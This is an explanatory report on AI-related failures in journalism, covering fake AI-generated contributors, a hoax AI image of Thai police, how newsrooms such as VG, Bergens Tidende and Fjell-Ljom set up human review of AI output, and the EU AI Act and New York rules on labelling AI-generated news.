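In April 2026 the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, published an opinion column about gig work by a contributor who turned out to be using an invented identity. Sending guidelines wouldn't have helped, because the contributor was already deceiving the site. Opinion editor Kevin Edwards saw nothing unusual in the column and became suspicious only when the author's invoice carried a different name. He told readers that he then found the author's social media links were dead and that AI had generated the portrait. Wired had discovered another false author in much the same way in 2025, after an odd request for payment.

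The column, under the name Joseph Wales, conveys local feeling through front porches in the Delta, church fellowship halls and a closing passage on what Mississippi taught the author. Yet it doesn't name a single Mississippi town, shop or resident, and it attributes its main statistic to "different studies". Edwards has spent most of his life in the Delta, and the column still got past him. Local knowledge helps an editor catch wrong details, but this column had hardly any details that could be wrong, so asking for specifics, such as which porch and in which town, might have helped more.

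Edwards pulled three other columns that showed similar signs. The site now plans to train its staff, tighten its editing, recruit writers through local networks and publish more on Mississippi topics. These steps should keep out many impostors, but they could make it harder for real newcomers with no contacts to get published. Edwards rejected AI detectors as not very reliable, perhaps too quickly. The detector in the American newspaper audit wrongly flagged very few older opinion pieces, so a flag is enough reason to call the author, though not to accuse them.

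### A police joke from Thailand

On 21 May 2026, a police station in Lopburi province in Thailand posted a picture on Facebook of officers in sequinned dancers' costumes around a man they had arrested. According to Ponsford's *Telegraph, Sun and Mirror hoaxed by AI picture of Thai police* (2026), The Telegraph, The Sun, the Mirror, the Express and GB News reported that the officers had gone undercover as a dance troupe, and the Daily Star put the story on its front page. But the sergeant who ran the page had used AI to add the costumes. He wanted to show a cute and humorous side of the police, according to The Star's *Viral image of Thai policemen in dresses is fake, say cops* (2026). The newspapers hadn't used AI, but their editors still had to judge what an AI-altered image meant.

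Many people in Thailand had already seen pictures like this. *Thai police chase criminals* (Lok, 2026) reports that in January, police in another town added Disney princess gowns to an arrest photo, and Thai readers joked about how muscular the princesses were. A follow-up based on a Japanese cartoon got more than 18,000 shares. A Thailand-based agency editor told Ponsford that the later image was also suspicious because it included a female dancer, and police there never include civilians in such photos. Someone who knew these habits would have seen the post as the latest in a run of jokes, but the British papers took it for a strange piece of news.

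But lack of cultural knowledge was only part of the problem. The picture's absurdity didn't prove it was fake, because Thai police really had put on a lion costume to catch a burglary suspect in February. A British editor still had other ways to find out that it was fake. Lok's article had appeared in English four months earlier in Singapore's Straits Times. The image also contained an invisible watermark from Google's AI tools, according to Full Fact's *Image of Thai police officers ‘undercover wearing drag’ is fake* (2026), and an editor could look for that without knowing anything about Thailand. Editors may have been reluctant to question a funny picture that came from the police. The Sun later wrote that it had used the picture in good faith.

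An earlier case raises doubts about whether being close to a culture offers much protection. Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* (2025) reports that five British outlets published pictures of earthquake damage that were very likely made with AI. Shamshad News, an Afghan broadcaster, was one of the first outlets to post them. Full Fact couldn't establish where Shamshad got them, but a London editor who relied on a local source would have been misled.

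The Thai story also made an arrested man who had not been tried part of an international joke. The Telegraph printed his name, and the sergeant said the details of the arrest were real. No correction dealt with this effect because the name was not an error.

### What a list of mistakes leaves out

If newspapers don't issue corrections for cultural misjudgements, a list built from admitted mistakes will contain few of them. Tobitt's list of 30 entries, sorted by main fault below, is consistent with this.

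| Main fault | Entries |
|---|---|
| False author, expert or byline | 12 |
| Invented, wrong or copied content | 9 |
| Use of AI by a genuine outside contributor | 4 |
| A chatbot's remarks left in the published text | 3 |
| Generated or altered picture | 2 |

No entry made the list mainly because a text misread a culture or insulted a community. The picture from Thailand comes closest, but it is listed because newspapers believed it. The list omits the Microsoft poll and the Klan column, although both drew wide attention at the time.

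That doesn't prove under-recording. Tobitt set out to collect the main cases, and her heading refers to fake authors and AI-generated articles. She also leaves out some plainly factual failures, including the earthquake pictures, and the two German outlets that deleted articles with undisclosed AI, which DW's *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026) covers. Cultural mistakes may also be rare in print because people stop them earlier, as the student journalists did with the TikTok scripts. A list of published failures can't show whether reviewers catch nearly all such mistakes or nobody reports the ones they miss.

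Other registers may miss the same kind of mistake. OECD's *Senior Journalist Suspended for Publishing AI-Generated Fake Quotes* (2026) is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The entry counts the case because the journalist explicitly used AI and the AI hallucinated. A translation tool that chose "march" over "parade" would not have hallucinated, and readers usually could not tell that a tool had chosen the word.

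The errors people find tend to be ones they can check against a source. In at least six of the nine entries about wrong or copied content, someone outside the newsroom apparently noticed first. In one case, a Dutch novelist saw that a magazine had got the plot of his book wrong. A reader who finds a headline demeaning has no such proof, so an editor can easily treat the complaint as a matter of opinion.

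Even a known error may go uncorrected. Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, admitted in 2026 that months earlier he had noticed invented quotations in two of his newsletter articles and left them in. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that NRC, the Dutch newspaper he used to edit, found fabricated quotations in 15 of his 53 posts. The Times and The Sun removed the earthquake pictures without telling readers, so their own pages have no record of the mistake.

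A list of failures also can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the articles that were fine. If the flagged articles that researchers read by hand for the American newspaper audit were typical, roughly 4,000 of the articles its detector labelled as AI-generated in the summer of 2025 contained a hallucinated claim. Tobitt's list has four entries from those months for the whole world. Her list can't show that AI is making journalism worse either, because there is no matching list of the mistakes people make without it.

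Publishers' explanations aren't always reliable either. In May 2025 the Danish newspaper Politiken ran an AI-generated fact box with wrong information about an author's books and prizes. Its correction linked the errors to tests of new tools based on the paper's archive, and said the required human check had not been done properly. But editor-in-chief Amalie Kestler told a trade magazine that someone had used an open AI tool instead of the paper's own, which means the correction pointed readers to the wrong tool. Politiken's publisher, JP/Politikens, wrote its values into the software it builds, but this has no effect when a journalist uses a different program.

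The newsrooms on Tobitt's list are also mostly in Britain, North America, Australia and north-western Europe. None is in Africa, where editors complained about misread idiom and mispronounced names. To find out how often its check works, a newspaper would have to record what its reviewers change or stop, as well as what readers complain about. That record would include Edwards' three withdrawn columns and the phrase about "working capital" that a colleague caught at TV2.

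## How newsrooms build the checkpoint

In September 2023 VG, Norway's largest newspaper, wrongly reported in an AI summary that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot. He had posed as a Viking for a photographer, and the model had misread a word. The sports editor apologised and said the paper had never meant to report his death. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Tεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of an essay by Christoph Trattner, reports that Norwegian newsrooms kept their AI summaries but added human review before publication. At the papers Trattner works with, an editor now reads every summary.

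VG may already have had such a person, though. WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, says a journalist was always involved in reviewing VG's early GPT-4 summaries. If that rule applied in September 2023, either the reviewer missed the error or somebody skipped the review. A newsroom that requires a person to be involved still has to decide what starts the check, what the reviewer can see, whether she can stop the item and what to record.

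### A machine that screens first

Trattner published a fuller account in November 2026, based on answers from the AI unit at Schibsted Media, which owns VG, and from two newspaper editors, one at Schibsted's regional paper Bergens Tidende and one at Fjell-Ljom. He points out that he isn't neutral. Schibsted Media and Bergens Tidende help fund the research centre he directs at the University of Bergen, and he is preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom. None of the three organisations had measured what a check costs.

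At VG, a model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each new article, about 200 times a day. Another model screens the suggestion before any journalist sees it. In October, across all the newsrooms that use the system, the screening model rejected about one in six attempts. A journalist checks what gets through, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

If VG's rate matched the average and the system made one attempt per article, it would reject about 33 suggestions a day. That probably spares journalists some bad headlines, but the figure doesn't show how many of the 33 were bad or how many bad ones passed. To find out, someone would have to read a sample of the rejected and passed suggestions. Cultural faults are the most likely to pass, since models that graded answers about Igbo life were poor judges of whether the content was true to the culture. The journalist also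 sees fewer faults because of the screen, which may make her less likely to notice the ones that remain.

An editor can easily refuse an AI-generated headline because she can write her own in a minute, but refusing a whole AI-drafted article leaves her with empty space on the page.

Another VG tool, Buddy Reader, runs only when a journalist asks for it. VG (2026) describes it on the website of OpenAI, whose models power many of VG's tools, so the account is partly advertising. A reporter gives the tool a nearly finished draft and picks a "buddy" for a task such as finding repetition, explaining a difficult word or writing a poll. Buddy Reader handles around 400 queries a week, and a journalist must review every suggestion before using it. Microsoft's software put a poll beside a death report without anyone asking for one, whereas a VG reporter would have seen the poll while still thinking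 about the story.

She can also open the Buddy Reader inside the system she writes in, which probably matters more than it sounds. Gutierrez Lopez, Porlezza and colleagues (2022), in *A Question of Design*, observed or interviewed 22 people at the BBC and The Times. The journalists were generally open to AI tools that helped them, but the technologists struggled to fit the tools into newsroom routines. The BBC fieldwork ended in April 2020, but people will still skip a check on a busy night if it needs a separate window and another password.

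### What the check costs at Bergens Tidende

Reporters at Bergens Tidende publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. The paper doesn't currently let AI write them, but when a reporter finishes a story, a tool writes a short version, which the reporter and then an editor check. The paper's development editor gave Trattner these estimates.

| Step | Minutes per short version |
|---|---|
| Reporter writes it by hand | 3–5 |
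| Reporter checks the tool's version | A few seconds to 2 |
| Editor looks at it | 1–2 |

On these figures the reporter always saves time, because even the slowest check takes a minute less than the fastest writing. Whether the newspaper saves time overall depends on whether the editor would also read a version the reporter wrote. If she would, her time is the same in both cases. If she reads the short version only because a machine wrote it, her reading adds time, and at worst four minutes of checking replace three minutes of writing.

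The development editor also guesses that about one short version in ten needs a fix. The next table uses the middle of each range (4 minutes to write, 1 for the reporter's check and 1.5 for the editor) and assumes that a fix takes as long as writing from scratch, so fixes add an average of 0.4 minutes per version. The last row covers a colleague who didn't write the story and has to read all 800 words first, at 240 words a minute.

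| Who checks | With the tool | By hand | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reporter, and an editor who would read either version | 2.9 min | 5.5 min | 2.6 min |
| The reporter, and an editor who reads only machine versions | 2.9 min | 4.0 min | 1.1 min |
| A colleague, and an editor who would read either version | 6.2 min | 5.5 min | −0.7 min |

At 15 to 20 stories a day, the savings in the top row total 39 to 52 minutes for the whole paper, and those in the middle row total about 17 to 22. Either amount is useful but too small to free a reporter for an investigation.

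In the last row the saving disappears because the colleague spends more than three minutes learning what the reporter already knew. Real cases could take much longer, since the colleague may also have to look at documents or call someone. Trattner cites a survey of 1,150 American employees, who reported spending nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't. Those documents were longer and the times are self-reported, but the person who had to deal with the problem was often someone who hadn't done the work.

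The development editor told Trattner that there are "almost never hallucinations" in the summaries, but Johanna Johansson of Schibsted's AI unit told him that hallucinations are "surprisingly common". Trattner thinks both can be right, because Johansson meant AI-generated content in general and the editor meant summaries of a text the reporter has just finished. Reporters may also miss some errors. As far as Bergens Tidende knows, it has never published a critical mistake in one of these summaries, but it would only know if somebody noticed one and told the paper.

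### What the author is likely to overlook

A reporter can check a summary of her own story in seconds because she compares it with her memory. She would have stopped the Haaland summary at once, and she would notice if a summary reversed the council's nine-to-six vote. But she also fills gaps from memory. If the summary of the parade story says shopkeepers "could open" this year, she may not notice the implication that they were forced to close before, because she knows they weren't.

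She is also poor at spotting errors that were there before the tool started. If she misheard a figure at the meeting, the summary will match her notes. If she habitually writes "march", a summary with "march" in it will look right to her. And if she never found the residents' objection on Facebook, she won't notice that the summary lacks it. At Bergens Tidende, the tool's usual faults are clumsy grammar and leaving out what the reporter considers the most important point. Nobody asks the residents of the new street, who might have picked a different point.

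The editor can make up for some of this because she wasn't at the meeting. Her check would catch more if she read the short version before the full story, as many subscribers will, and asked herself what she would believe if she read nothing else. This takes no extra time. But it won't help with a word that neither woman recognises as loaded. At TV2, it took an economics journalist from outside the project to spot "working capital".

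Another advantage of the Bergens Tidende design is that the tool works from the finished story, so if the reporter has left out the name of the baker's shop, the short version shouldn't contain it.

### When nobody wrote the story

The easy check depends on a story having an author. Business Insider's AI news desk has editors but no reporter behind each story, and Mediahuis, which publishes about 25 titles in five countries, has tried a similar process with more steps. Tobitt's *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting* describes the plan that Ana Jakimovska, the company's head of AI strategy, presented in February 2026.

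Mediahuis is building a database of sources such as parliaments, news agencies and politicians' social media posts. A commissioning agent (a model set up to do one job) picks stories that suit a title's readers and have "public value". Other agents write the story, choose pictures, and check for legal problems and factual errors. A person then reviews the story and publishes it.

That person is worse off than the colleague in the last row of the table, because she can't ask the reporter anything and would need to read the sources as well as the story. If the fact-checking agent flags a doubtful claim, she can start there, but she has no list of what the commissioning agent passed over. Jakimovska wants to free the company's 2,000 journalists for what she calls signature journalism, which includes interviewing people and understanding communities. The company would therefore use AI agents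 for routine news and reporters for the rest, which works well as long as it can tell which news is routine.

The plan also includes an agent that monitors discussion of a story and sends an editor an outline for an opinion piece when opinions become polarised. Few newsroom designs try to measure a societal effect, and this one uses the result to suggest more coverage. The same signal could prompt an editor to reread the story or hold the next alert. If angry comments about the parade doubled in an hour, the paper would do better to call the police and the organisers before commissioning a column.

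### Sorting the work by what an error would do

Fjell-Ljom, a small newspaper in Røros, Norway, has used AI on hundreds of stories since January 2026. Vold (2026), in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* ("the newsroom must own the workflow, not just the test"), describes what she and her colleague Iver Waldahl Lillegjære learned as the newspaper's editors. They started by asking which model was best, and found that the models invented quotations, mixed up dates and sums, lost context and sounded more certain than the sources. The errors appeared where the task was unclear, the model lacked context or nobody had decided where a person must check the output.

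Their answers amount to a set of risk tiers.

| Kind of task | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules can do it | Ordinary software, without generative AI |
| Support work, such as summarising documents or suggesting headlines | A model, with checks |
| It needs journalistic judgment or an assessment of sources, or an error would have serious consequences | A person has the last word |

One check deals with quotations. When the paper asked a model to summarise the minutes of a meeting, the summary several times included invented quotations that roughly matched the content, although the minutes contained none. The editors reduced the problem by adding a step in which the model checks the quotations in its own answer. Going by the paper's own tiers, ordinary software might do this better. It could search the minutes for the exact words between quotation marks and block the summary if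 they weren't there. This search would have caught the invented Poilievre quotation if the reporter had supplied the speech, but it would not work on a translated quotation.

Tiers based on the task have a weakness, because a routine task can involve a sensitive subject. Summarising council minutes normally belongs in the middle tier, but it belongs higher if the minutes include a new parade route. So whoever handles the item needs to be able to move it up a tier without asking permission, and preferably without a long explanation.

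Fjell-Ljom runs models from the French company Mistral on its own machine, which sends nothing to outside services. This protects its sources and ensures that the model changes only when the paper changes it, so test results stay valid. A newsroom whose supplier can't offer a fixed version can't be sure of that. The drawback is that local models aren't always as good. The paper has tried its tools on plenty of real work, but Vold acknowledges that it has no fixed set of test stories to run again whenever a model or prompt changes. She wants to build one next.

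### Who may approve what

Larger organisations put more weight on choosing the right reviewer. In August 2023 the Associated Press told its staff to treat AI output as "unvetted source material", according to Poynter (2023), and so to check it as they would a tip from a stranger. The agency's *Updates to generative AI standards* later assigned a reviewer to each of three experiments: a member of the Spanish-language translation staff would edit translations, a journalist would edit summaries and an editor would review headlines.

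AP has since revised these rules. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reports that staff can now use AI for more tasks, including early research and document summaries, and that a journalist must review all output. If the new rules require only "a journalist", they are weaker on translation than the old ones, but this report is short and second-hand. White's news roundup, *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (2026), reports that AP announced updated standards in October, which may be a further revision or a fuller version of the same one.

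AP's review requirements depend partly on the technology used. News Machines' *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust* describes a firm rule that a journalist must review everything before it reaches customers. But AP's automated earnings stories have gone straight to the wire since 2014, so the rule presumably applies only to generative AI.

Coda's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) has a stricter rule for translation than most. Coda, an online publisher, lets its journalists start from a machine translation, but a fluent speaker must review any translation it publishes. This prevents a night editor from approving a Polish version she can't read. A fluent reviewer may still miss meanings that the audience would notice. The heritage speakers in the test of Persian politeness did worse than native speakers, and someone who learned Spanish in Madrid may not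 know what a word suggests in Honduras. Coda also requires journalists to check quotations from AI transcripts against the original audio. This is slow, but it means the reviewer doesn't have to rely on her impression of the text.

The AI policy at OPB, the public broadcaster in the US state of Oregon, is unusual because it covers faults other than factual errors. Journalists and editors must review, verify and approve all AI-assisted material, and when they use AI in reporting they also look for missing context and misleading framing. An editor at OPB could cite the policy if she objected to "march". The policy doesn't explain how to recognise the problem, although it does tell her to rely on diverse sources and not to treat AI as a replacement for reporting from communities.

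The BBC's refreshed editorial guidelines require human oversight and editorial approval for any product that uses AI, and warn that algorithmic bias can cause inaccuracies, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. James Fletcher told the Reuters Institute that thousands of BBC staff make editorial decisions every day, mostly alone, and can turn to a central team when they need support. He wants AI governance to work the same way. This uses expert time well, but staff will ask for help only if they suspect a problem. TV2's intern had no doubts about "working capital", so she wouldn't have asked a central team. Showing every story to a colleague would cover such cases.

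The BBC probably has time to do both. *Balancing Automation and Accuracy* (Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026), an analysis of public documents, reports that Style Assist cut manual rewriting from 30 minutes to under five, with human review still compulsory. It isn't clear whether the five minutes include the review. Even if they don't, an editor could review each story for ten minutes and a colleague from the region for another five, and the BBC would still save ten minutes per story. At Bergens Tidende, five more minutes on every summary would cancel the time saved.

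Reuters has the least time for human review. Its fastest financial alerts appear in roughly seven seconds, long enough for a person reading 240 words a minute to read about 28 words. That might be enough time to compare one figure with a company's press release, but not to think about how people will take the news.

All of these are written rules, except for the BBC's and Reuters' times. In a Norwegian thesis, Kalleberg found that journalists kept control of AI output by checking it by hand and followed professional norms, while the formal guidelines were largely unknown or rarely used. If that is typical, a fluent-speaker rule will have more effect if the publishing system sends each Polish version to someone who reads Polish than if the rule is only written in a policy.

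### Limits, holds and records

A reviewer needs time as well as knowledge. Scroll hasn't published the number behind its review limit, but a newsroom could work out its own from the hours its editors have. An editor who has two hours a day for summaries and needs three minutes for each can check 40. The tool should stop producing summaries when nobody has time to check them, so that none reaches readers unreviewed.

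When time runs out, a publishing system can either release an item unless somebody objects or hold it until somebody approves. Holding is safer for the parade alert, since a late alert does less damage than a dangerous one, but it can be worse for a flood warning. An editor also needs to be able to hold an item without writing a replacement, because people in one experiment accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct the ones they flagged.

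Either system needs someone to be at work. In December 2024 nearly 500 Guardian journalists went on strike, and their union accused management of using ChatGPT and Claude to suggest headlines and write photo descriptions during the strike. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi note that management disputes the details. If the accusation is right, the paper relied most on these tools when most of its usual reviewers were on strike.

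A newsroom needs records to know whether these checks work, and the current designs include little record-keeping. Coda asks staff to note in the editorial record when AI played a material role in a story, but not to log every use. OPB tells the public what it used AI for. Both practices help someone trace an error later, but neither shows what the reviewer did. AP's old rules let reviewers edit "as necessary", and if the text comes out unchanged, nobody can tell whether the reviewer read it carefully or never opened it.

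In the Norwegian account, only the screening model's one-in-six rejection rate seems to come from a count. The times and the one in ten that needs fixing are an editor's estimates, probably because the software logs its rejections automatically and editors keep no such record. But a publishing system could save the machine's version beside the published one and count the differences, which would replace the one-in-ten estimate with a measured figure without adding to the editor's work. It could also prompt her for a one-word reason when she makes a change, such as "fact", "tone" or "harm". Jalalian Ebrahimi recommends a standard framework for reporting errors, which would let newsrooms compare their results.

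Written reasons matter because a good catch otherwise leaves no trace. Anika Collier Navaroli, who directs a journalism ethics centre at Columbia, makes a similar point about rules in Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines*: "Nobody celebrates a policy win, because that's just a regular good day." An editor who changes "march" to "parade" twice a week has found a fault in the tool, and her replacement will have to find it again if nobody writes it down.

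To find faults that the editor missed, somebody else has to read a random sample of what she approved, without knowing what she changed. Counting her edits won't reveal those faults. AP reviews its rules monthly and Coda every six months, but such reviews don't replace this check.

### Which checks would catch a cultural mistake

None of these newsrooms has published a test of how its check handles cultural meaning or likely harm. The table applies their rules to three possible faults in an AI version of the parade story, assuming the reviewer follows each rule.

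| Check | The vote comes out as 6–9 instead of 9–6 | "Parade" becomes "march" | The story names the baker's shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation check (Fjell-Ljom) | No | Only inside a quotation | No |
| Reporter checks the short version (Bergens Tidende) | Yes | If she knows the word is loaded | If she knows whose shop it is |
| Fluent speaker reads the translation (Coda) | Yes, with the original beside her | If she knows the local dispute | Unlikely |
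| Review for context and framing (OPB) | Yes | Probably | Perhaps |
| Agent watches the discussion (Mediahuis) | No | If readers object | Possibly too late |

Most of the designs handle the vote count well because the correct figure can be looked up. Only OPB instructs the reviewer to look for the kind of fault in "march"; under the other designs, catching it depends on what she happens to know. The sentence naming the baker's shop is harder still because it is true, fair and in context. Fjell-Ljom's tiers take into account what an error would do, but naming the shop isn't an error. None of these rules requires anyone to consider what people might do after reading an accurate story.

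A newspaper could add that question through a simple procedure. The parade paper might work with people from both communities to list subjects that require an extra check, such as religion, deaths, children and named private addresses. Any staff member could also request the check for a story whose subject isn't on the list. An editor would then read the story with its headline, alert and translations, call someone who knows the street, and record what she asked and what she decided. She could hold the alert while she waited for an answer.

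Two ten-minute calls a day would use up about half of the time the summary tool saves at Bergens Tidende in the better case, and nearly all of it in the worse case.

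## Who answers for the published text

A newspaper in the European Union also has a legal reason to have a person check its AI-generated text. If nobody does, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act may require the newspaper to label the text.

### The duty to disclose and its exemption

The duty falls on deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system rather than supply it. They must disclose that a text is AI-generated or AI-manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The label has to be clear and must appear no later than the reader's first sight of the text. Deployers are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. (There is a separate exception for law enforcement.)

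The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) explain how it interprets each part, although a court could disagree. Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, with or without a subscription. It informs the public if it conveys knowledge, opinions or facts. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health, consumer safety and cultural developments that people may debate. The parade story could fit one of the guidelines' examples, an AI summary on a newspaper's website of a human-written article about a town council's decision.

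Human review means someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks the facts. Editorial control means an editor-in-chief or similar authority can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and does so in practice. It isn't enough to correct the spelling, have a policy, use a second AI system as the reviewer or approve the text after a cursory look. If AI makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies.

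The table applies the guidelines to the parade paper, assuming the paper is in the EU and has an editor-in-chief responsible for everything it publishes.

| Item | Human check | Label needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the council story | An editor compares it with the story and checks the facts | No |
| Polish version | The night editor approves it but can't read Polish | Yes |
| Phone alert | None, because a tool writes and sends it after the story's sign-off | Yes |
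| Chatbot's answer to one reader | None | No, because only that reader can see it |

The alert could do the most harm of the four, and a label wouldn't make it safer. The guidelines also require the reviewer to know the subject, but they don't mention knowing the readers. An editor who confirmed the nine-to-six vote but missed the word "march" would probably still qualify for the exemption. A newspaper can therefore comply fully without anyone considering what the story means to the two communities or what it might lead people to do.

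The European Commission confirms that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. AI systems that were on the market before that date have until 2 December, according to the Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The page doesn't make clear whether the extra time covers a newspaper that uses an older model or only the model's supplier. The law firm Reed Smith treats 2 August as the deadline for Article 50(4), so a careful publisher would have complied by then. The trade site PPC Land reports that publishers risk fines of up to 3% of turnover.

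### How a newspaper proves that someone checked

The code, which the European Commission (2026) published in June, is voluntary. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have since accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. Publishers already subject to editorial standards under media law can rely on their existing procedures to claim the exemption. Other signatories need a written policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and outlines the staff and procedures for review. They don't have to document each review.

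The Irish law firm William Fry calls the guidelines' standard a high bar and says publishers will need documented workflows. But a documented workflow shows only how the check is supposed to happen. Suppose one newspaper's editor reads every summary against its source, while another's clicks "approve" on sixty an hour. The second newspaper should be labelling its summaries, but both could give a regulator the same description of their procedures. Saving each machine draft with the published text would help the regulator tell them apart. The code allows publishers to record more about their reviews but doesn't require it.

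Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television took part in the working groups on the code but doubts that the exemption will work well in practice. She told the Reuters Institute that it is easy to go "one step further and end up with an almost ready final piece". A journalist who starts by asking a tool for background may then accept an outline, a few paragraphs, and finally a draft. Because the journalist has read everything along the way, they may feel that they have reviewed it, even if they never opened a source. Neither the code nor the guidelines say how a regulator would detect this.

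The weak standard of proof helps keep the authorities out of newsrooms. To get stronger proof of who changed what in a draft, an official might have to look at unpublished material and perhaps the names of sources. Under the code, the commitment on human review must not affect editorial independence or the protection of sources.

Publishers have a reasonable argument for exempting reviewed text from AI labels. Diane Kennedy, president of the New York News Publishers Association, opposed a state bill that has no such exemption. She objected that a publisher would have to label even an accurate AI-generated story "as though it was lacking in credibility", according to Straight Arrow News' *New York wants cigarette-style labels on AI-generated fake news*. A newspaper that has checked a story and takes responsibility for it has arguably given readers something more useful than a label.

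The same article cites a Gallup survey in which more than a third of respondents said they would trust information less if the outlet disclosed AI help with the writing, while only 7% would trust it more. These numbers support Kennedy's worry, but they also show why a publisher might be tempted to count a glance as a review, since a label may lose it some readers' trust and clicking "approve" takes almost no effort.

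### New York's bill drops human review

The first version of New York's FAIR News Act, on the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) page, has sections on oversight of AI systems, disclosure to news workers and workplace protections. The version the legislature passed in June 2026 covers only transparency and enforcement. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) confirms that legislators removed the requirement for human oversight. The bill still requires labels on news that is "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" by AI.

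The FAIR News Act passed the Senate 53–7 and the Assembly 130–1, according to the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). It becomes law only if Governor Kathy Hochul signs it, and she has until 31 December to decide. She had not acted on it by 1 October and doesn't appear to have done so by late November.

Governor Hochul's other decisions on AI bills have been mixed. She has signed a law that makes advertisers label AI-generated performers. But in November she vetoed a bill that would have required AI platforms to warn users about possible errors, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). She objected that the bill treated all generative AI the same regardless of context and could conflict with free-speech protections. Opponents of the FAIR News Act make similar objections.

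According to R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the bill, the state's attorney general could demand documents, seek fines of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for later ones, and ask a court to stop publication. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that officials might use this last power for political censorship. Jon Schleuss, president of the journalists' union NewsGuild, supports the bill because newsrooms can change their own AI guidelines whenever they like and nobody can enforce them. Both concerns are justified. Only four of the 52 newsroom policies that Becker's team collected had any enforcement mechanism, but a court order to stop publication is a drastic remedy for a missing label.

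The bill exempts only content that is eligible for copyright. In the United States, eligibility depends on how much of the creative work a person did, not on whether anyone checked the result. If an editor checks every fact in an AI draft and finds nothing to change, the draft probably qualifies for the EU exemption, but it might still need a label in New York because she added no writing of her own. If she rewrote the whole draft in a livelier style without checking any facts, it could be exempt in New York but need a label in the EU. A newspaper with readers in both places would have to record both how much its editors wrote and what they checked.

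### The Politico arbitration

The American news company Politico had agreed to human oversight in its contract with its journalists' union. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that it had broken that contract with two AI products. "Live Summaries" covered the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, and Capitol AI Report-Builder made policy reports for paying subscribers. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the company launched both without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight. The contract required 60 days' notice, according to *NewsGuild-CWA Journalists Win Historic Victory Against AI Misuse*, a report from another union, NABET-CWA.

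Ponsford (2025) reports in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* that Politico's AI summaries appeared at the top of the homepage without human editing and outside the normal publishing system. The NewsGuild (2026) says Politico has since agreed to shut down the report builder and not to bring back the summaries. These accounts rely heavily on the unions, so they leave out most of Politico's defence.

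The three sets of rules treat the final check quite differently.

| Rule | Is human review compulsory? | Does review remove the need for a label? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | No, a publisher can use a label instead | Yes, if someone also holds editorial responsibility | In force since August 2026 |
| New York's FAIR News Act | No | Not by itself | Awaiting the governor's decision |
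| Politico's union contract | Yes | The ruling concerned oversight, not labels | Enforced in November 2025 |

Of the three, only the contract requires a person's involvement, and it covers about 260 journalists. It also avoids Rottman's objection, since Politico had accepted the terms itself. The ruling doesn't bind other publishers, though their unions may demand similar clauses. The ruling came more than a year after the convention, too late to help people who read the summaries on the night.

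### Whether the last editor is a moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the nearest operator takes the blame when a highly automated system fails, even though designers and managers made many of the decisions that led to the failure. She points out that, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation at the operator's expense. She developed the idea from accidents such as the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots had just over four minutes to work out what was happening before the plane hit the sea.

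An editor is in this position only if she had little control over an error but takes the blame for it, while those who had more control escape it. Control varies a lot between newsroom jobs. An editor generally has more control than the pilots did, because a draft doesn't change while she reads it and she can refuse to publish it. The New York Times reporter who used the invented Poilievre quotation could have looked up the speech, so it was fair to hold him responsible. The night editor with the Polish translation is much closer to this position.

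It also fits the intern who blamed herself for errors in TV2's election quiz, although the broadcaster had chosen to give the job to a beginner. Hers is a mild case, since nobody seems to have punished her.

When Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 media professionals, six said that a human author or editor would be responsible for an AI error, though most of them were answering hypothetical questions. Yu and colleagues argue that formal control is different from meaningful oversight, which requires the ability to inspect and influence the decisions that matter. An editor who never sees what a research tool left out has only formal control over that omission.

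Under the Commission's guidelines, editorial responsibility belongs to whoever has ultimate legal responsibility for publication, such as the publishing company, an editorial board or an individual. That would rarely be the night editor. The disclosure duty in Article 50(4) also falls on the organisation that uses the AI, so the article doesn't shift the blame onto her. Her employer could still discipline her for an error she had no real chance of catching.

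The model's supplier has fewer obligations here. Article 50 requires it to put machine-readable marks on AI output but doesn't make it responsible for a false sentence in a news story. Other laws, many of them national, determine whether someone libelled in the story can sue the publisher, the editor or the supplier.

In the Politico case, nobody reviewed the software's output before it reached the homepage, so the arbitrator held the company responsible for launching the software. If Politico had assigned one tired editor to approve the live summaries, the dispute might have been about her mistakes.

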